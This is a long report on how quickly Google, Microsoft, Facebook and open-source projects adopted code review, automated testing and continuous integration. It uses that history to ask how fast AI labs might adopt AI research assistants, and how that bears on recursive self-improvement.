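# How fast large technology companies adopted new developer tools, and what that says about AI research assistants

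## What is being compared, and how adoption is counted

Large software companies change their engineers' tools every few years. Since the mid-2000s, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others have moved engineers onto online code review, automated testing, new systems for storing and building code, rented cloud servers and, most recently, AI systems that write code. Some of these changes took months and others took most of a decade. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, are now introducing AI research assistants, which are AI systems that carry out parts of AI research, such as writing experiment code, running experiments and analysing results.

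If AI assistants become able to do much of AI research, could earlier rollouts of developer tools help predict how long a lab would need to make use of them? A rollout is the period from a tool's first availability inside a company to its routine use there. A reference class is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one, and people disagree about whether these rollouts are a good reference class for AI research.

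How long a lab takes to adopt an AI research assistant matters because the assistant helps to build its own successor, and if that successor is better at research, the next one may arrive sooner. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, though strictly the term means an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human involvement. If a lab needs years to reorganise its work around each new assistant, this process is slow however capable the assistant is, and governments and outside evaluators have time to react. If a lab needs only weeks, they mostly don't have time to react.

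METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some evidence that a weaker form of the loop, with people still in charge, is already running. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating AI research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express's summary, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The result covers one company and one kind of score, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown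 Calls* (2026), agreed that AI is speeding up the lab's research and added that it is hard to say exactly how much.

### Two views of how fast a lab can move

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the slow view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025 for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They split the path of a technology into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that people can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use them. Diffusion is the slower business of changing processes, organisations, laws and norms to suit. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck based on the essay, attaches an example, a yardstick and some "speed limits" to each stage:

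| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The last stretch from model to product; models that can do a task but not reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
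| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the last two stages move at human speed, and that a better model does little to hurry them. Factories took a long time to gain from electricity because owners had to change how they organised work, and they expect AI's large economic effects to take decades for similar reasons. In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they extend this to self-improving AI, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system and better technical design cannot remove them. The stages also feed back into one another. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, illustrates this with Waymo's self-driving cars, which still had to learn from painstaking road trials after some 20 years of development. The chess program AlphaZero, by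 contrast, surpassed every human player after three hours of play against itself. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, said that the framework holds "unless and until" some such discontinuity arrives, and that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt.

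The fast view treats the lab as different from other workplaces. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the decisive progress happens in relative isolation inside a lab, so it doesn't have to wait for customers and legislators to change their habits. Newman describes large numbers of AI researchers watching training experiments around the clock, stopping the unpromising ones early and giving the freed computing power to the rest. He says people with short timelines might reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that earlier tools forced companies to rearrange jobs around them, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to the job. They might also reply that coding may be a skill AI can learn mostly in the lab, more like chess than like driving. The opinion piece *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) in Daily Maverick reports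 that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast AI that outperforms leading human AI researchers during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reads METR's assessment as showing no clear bottleneck, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

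Much of this disagreement is about the period after a capable tool exists, which is the period a company's rollout history covers.

### The work that the tools change

An engineer edits a copy of the company's code on her own machine and proposes the edit in a pull request, which others can read. Automated tests run on it and a colleague reviews it. If both go well, the engineer merges it into the shared code. A build system then turns the shared code into a working program, which the company usually releases to a small share of its servers or users before the rest.

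Most of the older tools changed one part of that path. Code completion, which suggests the next few words or lines, is used at the start. Code review and automated testing are used in the middle, and cloud servers at the end. A coding agent, which plans, edits files, runs commands and tests its own work with limited human direction, covers several parts.

Research at an AI lab includes this path as part of a longer loop. A researcher starts with a guess, such as that a different mix of training text will make a model better at mathematics, then writes code to test it, runs a small experiment on a cluster of specialised chips and reads the results. If the results support the guess, the lab may include the change in a large training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and then evaluate the resulting model.

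### Five dates for one rollout

Research on how innovations spread has long distinguished two measures of speed. *Diffusion of innovations*, an archived encyclopedia article on the work of the sociologist Everett Rogers, defines the innovation-decision period as the time it takes to decide whether to adopt something, and the rate of adoption as the relative speed with which members of a group adopt it. Companies tend to conflate the two in their announcements, and they seldom make clear which of at least five possible events they counted as adoption.

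Availability is the date staff can first get the tool. First use is the first time a person uses it, so a company-wide date has to be based on a share of the staff, such as half. Routine use is continued use as part of ordinary work, and measuring it requires a threshold for how often a person must use the tool, such as three days a week, and another for how many people must do so. Cut-over is the date the company switches the old system off or makes it read-only. Absorption comes when the company has reorganised work around the tool and the gains show up in its output.

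Suppose a company with 1,000 engineers starts using a service that tests every pull request on central servers, in place of an old test machine that each team had to book.

| Months since availability | Event | Engineers who have tried it | Engineers who use it three or more days a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every engineer gets access | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Half have tried it | 500 | 90 |
| 14 | Half use it routinely | 880 | 500 |
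| 30 | The company switches off the old test machine | 1,000 | 940 |
| 48 | Teams have dropped the monthly testing week, and releases go out weekly | 1,000 | 950 |

The manager of the tools group can correctly say that the rollout took three months, and the finance director, who counts until releases got faster, can correctly say that it took four years. Under the definition given earlier, the time from availability to routine use, adoption took 14 months. That figure roughly doubles if routine use means 90% of engineers instead of half. If a pilot team of 20 people had the service for a year before everyone else, somebody could reasonably add 12 months to every figure. Economists often measure the 10-to-90 time, which is how long a tool takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its eventual level of use. This settles when to start counting, but not what counts as use.

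The five dates are not equally useful for every tool. Cut-over is the easiest to find because somebody has to announce it, but it is the least informative about whether engineers want the tool, since they have no alternative afterward. Some tools also never have a cut-over. Code completion replaces typing, which no company disables, and for now a researcher with an AI assistant can always go back to writing the experiment herself. Routine use and absorption are therefore the dates that allow a fair comparison between older tools and new assistants. First use is unsuitable because anyone with a chat window and a company login can try an assistant the first afternoon it is available.

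Statistics on the general public show how much this choice matters. Narayanan's slides cite research finding that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Newman describes a related dispute from the original essay. Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison omits hours of use and the price of a PC, and that AI adoption may have been much slower by some measures. Their objection is fair, but the usage figures behind it date from August 2024 and are weak evidence about use in late 2026.

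Their guide has a sharper example. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. This supports the guide's slogan that "deployment is not diffusion", since people had access to the models but few used them. Use then rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to use such a model. That fits less well with the view that adoption is slow, because a single product release greatly increased use after months of availability had not, and users had nothing new to learn.

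None of these figures measures intra-firm diffusion, the spread of a technology among the people and units of one company. A company can train its staff, set a mandate (a top-down requirement or target for using the tool) or remove the alternative, and no one can do these things to the public. A company can also count use precisely through telemetry, the usage data that tools record automatically, whereas researchers who study the public often have to rely on surveys.

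### Which rollouts leave a record

This report includes a rollout only if someone published its dates and at least one measure of progress, and most of the selection follows from that requirement. Google, Microsoft and Meta dominate the published record on developer tools because their engineers write papers and long blog posts about them. Netflix, Capital One, LinkedIn and the US government are included for the move to cloud servers, a large change that was partly public. Two smaller software firms widen the sample for coding agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic are included as the labs that have published the most about their own research assistants.

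The missing cases are mainly failures. In the blog post *Why Do Some Innovations Spread Slowly?*, Berkun argues that most new ideas are never adopted and that the examples people usually cite are a tiny, selected minority. The post is about ideas in general and proves nothing about build systems, but the same reasoning applies easily to them. Engineers who spend eight months on a tool that their colleagues then ignore have little reason to write a paper about it, and their employer has even less. Published cases therefore overstate how often rollouts succeed. They probably also understate how long rollouts typically take, because abandoned attempts have no completion date to include in an average.

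Age also distorts the record. A coding agent that a company introduced 12 months ago cannot yet have taken four years to absorb. Any gains so far must have come quickly, and any slower gains have yet to appear, so a direct comparison with a tool from 2008 favours the new tool.

The team that built a tool is often the one reporting its adoption. For research assistants, it is usually a lab that also sells the underlying model, and before METR's review outsiders had to rely mostly on what AI companies chose to disclose. This kind of reporting can make adoption look faster than it was. Published cases may also include a disproportionate number of long, difficult migrations, because a painful seven-year move makes a better conference talk than a smooth one that nobody noticed. We can't determine the net effect of these biases from the published cases.

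## Code review tools at Google and Microsoft

Code review is older than any of the tools for it, so a company has to spread both the habit or rule that someone other than the author reads each change and the software they read it in. Google made code review compulsory early and changed the tool later. Microsoft spread one tool widely and let each team decide how to review.

An AI lab asks much more of its researchers when a tool requires them to work in a new way than when it only speeds up something they already do every day.

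### Inspections in a meeting room

Formal code review began at IBM. Michael Fagan moved there from hardware engineering to software in 1971, according to his own *A History of Software Inspections* (2002). Hardware engineers looked for mistakes before production because an error in silicon meant scrapping the parts, and Fagan thought programmers should do something similar.

In Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), an inspection has five steps and a team of about four people: a moderator, the program's designer, its coder and a tester. The team gets an overview of the program, and each member then studies the documents alone. The team then meets, and one person paraphrases every piece of logic aloud while the others look for errors. They may not discuss fixes. After the meeting, the author corrects the errors and the moderator checks the corrections.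 If the corrections touch more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

These inspections took a lot of staff time. Fagan advised meetings of no more than two hours, and at most two a day, because people stopped noticing errors after that. The moderator had one day to write a report classifying each error by type and severity on a standard form. For systems programming, Fagan put the whole process at 90 to 100 person-hours. His hourly rates imply that this is the time needed to inspect the design for roughly 1,000 lines of code.

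He argued that inspections saved more work than they required, since an error cost 10 to 100 times more to fix late in a project than early. In one IBM sample, coding productivity rose 23% even after he counted the inspection time. At the insurer Aetna, a program written by two programmers took 46.5 programmer-days, including inspection meetings, compared with an automated estimate of 62. These results come from single projects that the method's inventor chose to report, and the Aetna saving is a comparison with a forecast, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages.

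Fagan recalls that colleagues at first ridiculed him and told him to stop the nonsense. He spent three and a half years refining the method with several hundred developers, and IBM later asked him to promote it in its other divisions. Yet in 2002, some thirty years after he started, he wrote that many organisations still did not use inspections and that very few had the training to do them fully. He blamed people's reluctance to change their working habits, and managers' fear that inspections would delay shipment. Inspections took 20% to 30% of the effort in the first half of a project, so managers saw the extra work well before the benefit. Fagan called managers' fear of delays a myth, though by then he ran a company, named after him, that worked on the method.

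Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, give a reason to think the managers had a point. A typical release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch added or changed about half a million lines and could need roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four, five or more people. For one release, they estimated that inspections alone stretched the schedule from 60 weeks to 70. That estimate covers a single release of a very large system, but the cause is common. Five busy people are rarely free at the same time, so the code has to wait. The forms also added work, though none of these authors measured how much paperwork alone discouraged companies.

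Porter and his co-authors wrote in 1995 that many software organisations had adopted Fagan's inspection process or a variation on it. But they also pointed to studies in which reviewers found most defects while reading alone, before the meeting. A Bell Labs team later reported in *Reducing inspection interval in large-scale software development* (2002) that inspections without meetings were just as effective as inspections with them. If so, companies could drop the meeting, the most expensive part of the practice, and keep most of the benefit.

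### Review in a tool

Review software does roughly that. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, in *Critique*, a book chapter about the tool of that name at Google, describe the usual sequence. Take an engineer who wants to correct a rounding error on an invoice:

1. **Upload.** She uploads a snapshot of her change. Critique shows the old and new code side by side, and automatic analysers start checking it for style problems and likely faults.
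2. **Assign.** She picks a reviewer. Critique can propose people with the authority to approve changes to those files, or a team can have a program hand out reviews among its members.
3. **Comment.** The reviewer attaches comments to particular lines and publishes them together. A comment counts as unresolved unless the reviewer marks it as optional.
4. **Revise.** She uploads a new snapshot or replies to the comments. Both of them can compare any two versions, and they may go round this loop several times.
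5. **Approve.** The reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Somebody responsible for that part of the code must also approve it, and this is often the same person.
6. **Merge.** If the automatic checks pass, she merges the change. In an emergency she can merge first and get the review afterward.

Code review tools let authors and reviewers work at different times, and they automatically record who objected to what. They can also enforce review, as Google's Critique does by normally blocking a merge without approval. Microsoft's equivalent, CodeFlow, tracked who had signed off but let the author merge regardless.

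### Google's rule and its tools

Google has required code changes to be reviewed since "very early on" in the company's history. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) doesn't give a year, though the researchers interviewed the employee who introduced the rule, one of the company's first. His main aim was to make developers write code that other people could understand, and finding bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit. He also said the rule marked Google's move from a research codebase, where people want to prototype quickly, to a production codebase that future engineers would have to read.

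This history affects the comparison with AI labs in two ways. Google never had to persuade thousands of engineers to start reviewing code, because it set the rule while it was small and later recruits joined a company that already worked that way. Google also designed the rule for code that lasts. An AI lab has such code, but it also has experiment scripts that a researcher may throw away next week, and the same rule may not suit both.

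The tools came years after the rule. Before Google had a web tool, its reviewers probably worked over email, as most large open-source projects did until the late 2000s. Then Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, joined Google and built Mondrian, a web-based review tool, as his first project there. Kennedy (2006), in *Google Mondrian*, reported that it was already in use across Google when van Rossum showed it publicly in a November 2006 talk. *Getting a Grip on Google Code*, a Slashdot post by the user netbuzz, dates his arrival to 2005. So Mondrian was written and came into wide use in less than two years. How wide is unclear, because "in use across Google" might mean that most engineers used it or that a few in every office did.

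Two open-source tools, Rietveld and Gerrit, descended from Mondrian. In *Invitation to try out open source code review tool*, van Rossum (2008) explained that he had hoped to release Mondrian itself, but as it grew popular inside Google, it became more closely tied to the company's private infrastructure. He wrote Rietveld, a similar tool, for projects outside Google and published its code on 5 May 2008. Söderberg (2020), in the lecture slides *Code Review at Google*, dates Gerrit to 2009, when it began as an offshoot of Rietveld's Python code and moved to Java. Google's Chromium browser project adopted Gerrit.

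Inside Google, Critique replaced Mondrian as the main code review tool sometime between May 2008 and January 2014. The chapter on Critique gives no date, but van Rossum was still describing Mondrian as Google's popular tool in May 2008, and Critique was in use by January 2014, when the logs that Sadowski and Söderberg's team analysed begin.

### How review works at Google

The 2018 study is the best account of code review at Google after the practice had settled. The researchers interviewed 12 Google employees, surveyed 98 engineers who had recently submitted a change (44 gave valid answers), and analysed Critique's logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016. More than 25,000 people wrote or reviewed those changes.

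Most changes were small and reviewed quickly. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one. Over 80% needed at most one round of revisions. The median wait for a first response was under an hour for small changes, and the median review took under four hours in total. Engineers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing other people's code.

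An earlier study of several companies, by Rigby and Bird, found median approval times of 14.7 to 19.8 hours in three Microsoft projects and 17.5 hours at the chipmaker AMD. It also found 15.7 hours for Chrome OS, a Google product, so being at Google wasn't enough to make a review fast. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviews in Critique are faster because the changes are small and the culture leads people to expect quick answers. They have no measurements from before Critique, so they can't show how much time the tool itself saved.

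All 44 survey respondents agreed that code review at Google was valuable, and internal surveys found that 97% of developers were satisfied with Critique. Respondents were less positive about whether the review of their own latest change had been a good use of time: 24 agreed, 14 were neutral and 6 disagreed. Only two said that the comments had found a bug. Developers seem to value code review in general more than they value a typical review.

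The respondents chose to answer, and the researchers mostly worked at Google, so some of the enthusiasm may come from selection bias. More importantly for this report, the researchers interviewed no research scientists. The figures describe general software developers, who are not the main intended users of an AI research assistant.

### Microsoft's CodeFlow

Bacchelli and Bird write in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) that each Microsoft product team had its own development culture and review rules. The review tool CodeFlow nevertheless became widespread "over the past two years", and more than 40,000 developers had used it by the time of writing. Most of the paper's data come from 2012, so the growth probably started around 2010. Bacchelli and Bird mention a first release but don't give its date.

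"Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review" examines whether review at Microsoft gave developers what they expected from it. The researchers watched and interviewed 17 people in 16 product teams, received survey replies from 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

Most people expected review to find defects. 44% of managers and 44% of programmers gave this as their top reason for reviewing code, while 39% of programmers put code improvements, such as better readability, first. However, only 14% of review comments were about defects, and 29% were about code improvements. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as an unusual case the programmer had forgotten, and very few concerned the design.

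Counting comments is a crude way to measure their value, since one warning about a security hole can matter more than fifty remarks about variable names. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out any error that a reviewer flagged once and the author fixed without replying. Still, the interviews supported the same conclusion, and several people complained that reviewers looked for easy mistakes.

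Bacchelli and Bird argue that reviewers often did not understand the change well enough to find anything deeper. In the survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, generally more detailed and insightful. CodeFlow could show a reviewer a change within seconds, but it could do much less to help the reviewer understand it. This limit matters more now that coding agents produce so much more code to review.

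### Which dates the record supplies

| Date | Mondrian (Google) | Critique (Google) | CodeFlow (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 2005 or 2006 | By January 2014 | Before 2012, exact date not given |
| First use | No count | No count | More than 40,000 developers by about 2012 |
| Routine use | Probably by November 2006, with no threshold | By 2016 at the latest | At least 2,000 developers in early 2012, share unknown |
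| Cut-over | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Absorption | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Bacchelli and Bird sent their survey to 2,000 Microsoft developers, chosen at random from those who had signed off at least one review a week on average since January 2012. That is a reasonable threshold for routine use, but the researchers don't say how many developers met it in total, so the number of routine users could be far higher than 2,000. The 40,000 figure counts everyone who had ever used CodeFlow, including anyone who tried it once and gave up.

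Google's record is stronger on routine use, at least for Critique, because every change to the main codebase went through review and the tool logged each step. The switch to Critique is less clearly documented. Even in the chapter on Critique, Sadowski and colleagues describe it as the most popular review tool at Google by a large margin, not as the only one.

The studies of Google and Microsoft don't show when either company's review tool began to affect its output. That would require comparing output, such as the rate of releases or the number of faults that reached users, before and after the tool arrived, but the studies describe review only once it was established.

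### Does a compulsory practice make a tool spread faster?

Mondrian and Fagan's inspections are both consistent with the idea that a new tool spreads quickly where the practice is already compulsory and slowly where the practice is new. Google's engineers already had to get their changes reviewed. Mondrian made this less tedious and was in wide use within two years. Fagan's inspections required people to do something they had not done before, and many companies still did not use them after thirty years.

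CodeFlow fits this explanation badly, because Microsoft had no company-wide rule and 40,000 developers still used the tool within a few years. Much of Microsoft was probably already reviewing code. Sutherland and Venolia had studied reviews there before CodeFlow became widely used, and a tester told Bacchelli and Bird that the choice of tool made little difference to his team. If so, a tool spreads more easily when people already do the work it supports, whether or not anyone forces them to.

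The inspections are a poor test for another reason. They were both new and very time-consuming, and we can't tell from these histories which of the two slowed their adoption. An equally new practice that took ten minutes might have spread through IBM in a year. Google's replacement of Mondrian with Critique would be the cleanest test, because the practice stayed the same and only the tool changed, but these accounts don't give dates for it.

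I think the tools spread quickly more because they took little time and felt familiar than because people were required to use them. This suggests that the parts of a research assistant that speed up existing work, such as drafting the code for an experiment, should spread about as fast as Mondrian did, or faster. Supervising a dozen agents that run experiments overnight is less familiar and takes up the time of people who have to understand the results, so Fagan's experience is the more relevant warning for that job.

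Compulsion does seem to affect how completely a tool is adopted. Google's engineers had to go through review to merge a change into the main codebase, whatever they thought of the software. At Microsoft, a team that lost interest in CodeFlow could change its own policy and stop using it.

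## Automated testing and continuous integration

Google made code review compulsory while it was small, but for years it left automated testing to each team's judgement. A group of engineers set out to change that in 2005, when the company had a large codebase with few tests and many people with settled habits. The change took about five years. Facebook took about one year to change how it released its website. The wider software industry had only partly adopted automated testing on every change fifteen years after the first tool for it appeared.

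### Why the tests come first

Continuous integration means that engineers merge their changes into the shared code often, and a server builds and tests the result each time. Suppose one engineer at an online shop changes how the site calculates delivery charges, and another changes how it stores addresses. Each change works alone, but together they give everyone in Norway free delivery. If both engineers merge on the same day, a test can fail that evening, when only a few changes could be the cause. If the shop merges everything once a quarter, someone has to search hundreds of changes for the pair that clashed. Any two changes rarely clash like this, but Tannenbaum writes in *Continuous Integration*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, that such clashes happen at Google on most days.

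Continuous deployment goes further by sending each change that passes its tests to users without waiting for a scheduled release. Google's programs are often too big to send out whole after every change, so teams there that want continuous deployment usually release the new code switched off, then turn it on for some users.

Both practices depend on tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. Bender's *Testing Overview*, another chapter of the same book, gives the example of a calculator test that subtracts 5 from 2 and fails unless the answer is -3. Bender concedes that writing tests can take as long as writing the feature they check, or longer. The benefit comes months later, often to a colleague who changes the same code. Without tests, a continuous integration server can confirm only that the code builds.

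Bad tests can be worse than none. Some fail occasionally for reasons unrelated to the change, and engineers who have chased a few of these false alarms stop trusting the other tests. According to Bender, some at Google even skipped tests when they submitted code. Google's teams therefore mostly run fast, reliable tests before a merge and slow ones afterward. Moving a check earlier can help a lot when a team is able to do it. Google Takeout, the service that lets people download their own data, had overnight deployments fail because its settings clashed. Its team started running a small copy of each server before every merge, which caught 95% of the servers that bad settings would have broken and halved the overnight failures.

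### Google's volunteers, 2005 to 2010

Google's first central test service failed. In the early 2000s, a team there built the Unit Test Framework, a small cluster of machines meant to run every test in the company's shared code. Mike Bland recalls in *The Chris/Jay Continuous Build* (2012) that as the code grew, results came back only about once a day, for everybody's changes at once. Most engineers ignored them, and many tests stayed broken. Bland joined Google in August 2005, so he probably learned the service's early history from colleagues, but his first team ran the service.

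The advertising engineers couldn't ignore their tests, because a bug in advertising cost money. Two of them, Chris Lopez and Jay Corbett, wrote a small system that ran on one desktop machine, tested only what each team cared about and gave results within minutes or hours. It spread through the advertising group and then to the teams that sat nearby.

Google's web server team maintained the program that answered every Google search. By 2005 its releases were slow, and at one point the team had to roll back more than 80% of them because of bugs that affected users. IT Revolution (2016), in a case study for *The DevOps Handbook*, quotes Bland on how fear stopped newcomers from changing a system they didn't understand and stopped veterans because they understood it too well. The team's leader, Bharat Mediratta, set a rule that nobody could add code without tests. Bender writes that emergency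 releases fell by half within a year, although the team was making more changes than ever. Other teams at Google found this convincing, but it is a before-and-after comparison for one team in serious trouble, and such a team may improve for several reasons at once.

Volunteers then formed the Testing Grouplet to spread the practice in their spare time. They considered asking senior management to mandate testing but decided against it. Bender explains that an order about how to write code would have gone against Google's culture and probably slowed progress, and that engineers who chose to write tests were more likely to keep doing it. The web server team's rule was a mandate, but it came from a technical lead the team worked with every day.

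The volunteers tried several ways to reach people, and some worked badly. Mediratta, in *Testing on the Toilet*, a summary of a talk he gave, calls the weekly beer parties fun but too inefficient. These lasted:

- **Orientation classes (from 2005).** Every new engineer heard an hour on automated testing, presented as if it were already normal at Google. The company was growing so fast that, within a year or two, engineers who had taken the class outnumbered those who had not. They started writing tests and asked their new teams why nobody else did.
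- **Testing on the Toilet (from April 2006).** Volunteers put one-page flyers about testing in the toilet cubicles. Some colleagues complained loudly on mailing lists, which at least meant that they were talking about testing.
- **Test Certified (from late 2005 or 2006).** This programme had five levels, and a team could reach each new one in about a quarter. Level 1 asked a team to set up an automatic build, measure how much of its code the tests ran, sort the tests by size, identify the unreliable ones and pick a quick set to run often. By level 5, every test was automatic and the fast ones ran before each change went in. A dashboard showed every team's level, and teams began to compete.

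Bender dates Google's "testing revolution" to 2005 and 2006. Bland's figures suggest a slower start, since only a few dozen teams had joined Test Certified by November 2006, when he toured several of Google's other offices to promote it. Some engineers surely wrote tests without joining the programme, so this count is too low, but it is a better guide to adoption than a recollection of when attitudes changed.

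Paid staff later took on much of the work. In mid-2007 Google created the Test Mercenaries, engineers who joined a product team full-time for months to improve its tests. Many of these teams first saw the automatic build as a nuisance and were slow to fix it, but by the end they usually valued the confidence it gave them. Bland also persuaded Google's new engineering productivity department to back Test Certified that summer, and he remembers that participation rose sharply afterward.

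Running the tests still took too long. On his first project with the Mercenaries, Bland tried some little-known internal tools that spread the work across spare machines in Google's data centres. They cut the time needed to fetch, build and test the code from well over an hour to about 17 minutes. Google introduced these tools across the company in January 2008, on a "fixit", a day when engineers put their usual work aside to deal with one kind of problem. In *Tools*, Bland (2012) credits the new tools, and the know-how that spread with them, with removing the excuse "I don't have time to test".

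The central platform came last and took longer than planned. In January 2008 Mark Striebeck, who managed the testing technology team, expected to offer a simple web form for setting up a team's build within a year. He then realised that the faster tools made possible a better service, which would test every change by running only the tests that the change could affect. He dropped the web form and started on this service, the Test Automation Platform (TAP). Engineers in Zurich grew tired of waiting and built their own stopgap in early 2009, which several hundred builds came to use.

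TAP reached the whole company in March 2010, again on a fixit day. Lopez and Corbett had designed their system to store every team's settings in one place, so the TAP team could import them weeks in advance and find out which tests would fail. Teams whose tests passed spent the day switching off their old builds. Lopez proofread the event's flyers and asked for one to include a mock advertisement saying he wanted people to kill the build named after him.

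Testing each change separately mattered because Google made so many. Its engineering tools team wrote that the company made more than 20 changes a minute and altered half of its files every month. At that rate, 1,200 new changes would arrive during an hour-long test run, and an engineer who found a fault would have to work out which of them had caused it. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* reports that a new way of choosing which tests to run first cut TAP's median time to detect a new breakage from 107 minutes to 37.

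TAP rolled out quickly, with a few weeks of preparation and a cut-over that many teams completed in a day. The practice of automated testing spread more slowly. About five years passed between the web server team's rule and TAP, and Google was still certifying teams after that. Test Certified had helped more than 1,500 projects by 2015, when an automatic scoring system replaced it. Testing began as a voluntary practice, but code review has been compulsory since the company's early days, and reviewers can now refuse a change because it has no tests.

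### Facebook's year

Facebook, now Meta, was already releasing new versions of its website often. In Facebook's interview *Release engineering and push karma*, Chuck Rossi, who became the company's first release engineer in 2008, traces the daily release to the way Mark Zuckerberg and the early engineers worked.

Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* reports that by 2016 the company was releasing its site three times a day. Engineers asked for the next release to include particular changes that had passed the automated tests, and release engineers selected 500 to 700 a day. The remaining changes went out in one weekly release. But the company was merging more than 1,000 changes a day, and the weekly release sometimes contained 10,000, which took too much work to coordinate by hand.

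In April 2016 Facebook decided to drop the picking and send the main branch of its code straight to users. It exposed more people to the new system in steps:

| Date | Share running code straight from the main branch |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | None (Facebook decides to make the change) |
| Between April 2016 and April 2017 | 50% of employees |
| Same period, next step | 0.1% of web traffic |
| Same period, next step | 1% of web traffic |
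| Same period, next step | 10% of web traffic |
| April 2017, over three days | 100% of production web servers |

Facebook gave no dates for the intermediate steps, so its engineers may have spent most of the year building tools or most of it monitoring 0.1% of the traffic. At each step the company tested whether its systems could cope with more frequent releases, and along the way it improved its release and review tools, testing, capacity planning and traffic routing. Since then, Facebook has released tens to hundreds of changes together every few hours. Each release goes to employees, then to 2% of the site's servers and then to all of them, and an engineer can halt it at any point. This falls slightly short of strict continuous deployment, and Facebook calls it "quasi-continuous".

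The account lists several benefits, such as fewer emergency fixes and no weekly release that needed everyone's attention at once, but it doesn't measure output before and after the change. We therefore know when Facebook switched over its web release process, but not when the company had absorbed the change.

The company's phone apps moved much more slowly. Facebook went from releasing them every four weeks to every two weeks and then every week, and in 2017 it was still picking the changes for each release by hand. Rossi (2016) explains that app developers merged their work as often as web developers did, in changes of similar size, and only the releases were slower. Facebook owned every part of its web system and could rebuild whatever slowed it down, but its phone apps relied partly on other companies' platforms and tools. Since the same company made both changes, its culture can't explain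 much of the difference.

### The industry's fifteen years

Grady Booch, a software engineer, introduced the phrase "continuous integration" in 1991, and Extreme Programming, a method for small teams that relies on short cycles and constant testing, made it a core practice. Martin Fowler introduced it to more people in a 2000 blog post, and in 2001 he implemented it in CruiseControl, the first continuous integration tool. *Usage, Costs, and Benefits of Continuous Integration in Open-Source Projects* (Hilton, Tunnell and colleagues, 2016) recounts this history and then measures how far the practice had spread.

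The researchers ranked public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, by how many users had starred them. They examined the top 50 by hand to see which testing services the projects used, and wrote a program that checked 34,544 projects for four of those services. A fifth company, CloudBees, sent them a list of its users. Of the 34,544 projects, 13,910, or 40%, used continuous integration. The true share was higher, because the count missed projects that ran it on private servers. In the most popular group of about 540 projects, 70% used it, and the figure fell to 23% as popularity declined.

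Hilton and colleagues emailed 4,508 people from organisations behind the 1,000 most popular projects to find out why some projects didn't use continuous integration. Of the 442 who replied, only 35 said they didn't use it.

| Reason for not using it | Share of non-users |
|---|---|
| Developers on the project don't know it well enough | 47% |
| The project has no automated tests | 44% |
| The project changes too rarely to need it | 35% |
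| They don't use it yet but would like to | 26% |
| It costs too much to maintain | 21% |
| It takes too long to set up | 18% |

Respondents could choose several reasons, and 47% of 35 people is about 16, so the order of the top two could easily be chance. The respondents also came from unusually popular projects, and 92% of everyone who replied used the practice, which suggests that enthusiasts were more likely to answer. Still, notably few blamed the tool, and the study's build data are consistent with their answers. A build took a little over eight minutes on average, and the median project had changed its settings file only 12 times.

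Projects with continuous integration averaged 0.54 releases a month, against 0.24 for projects without it. The projects that adopted it had averaged 0.34 beforehand, so about a third of the gap already existed. The rest might come from continuous integration or from other changes as the projects matured. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, treats frequent releases as a sign of a strong team.

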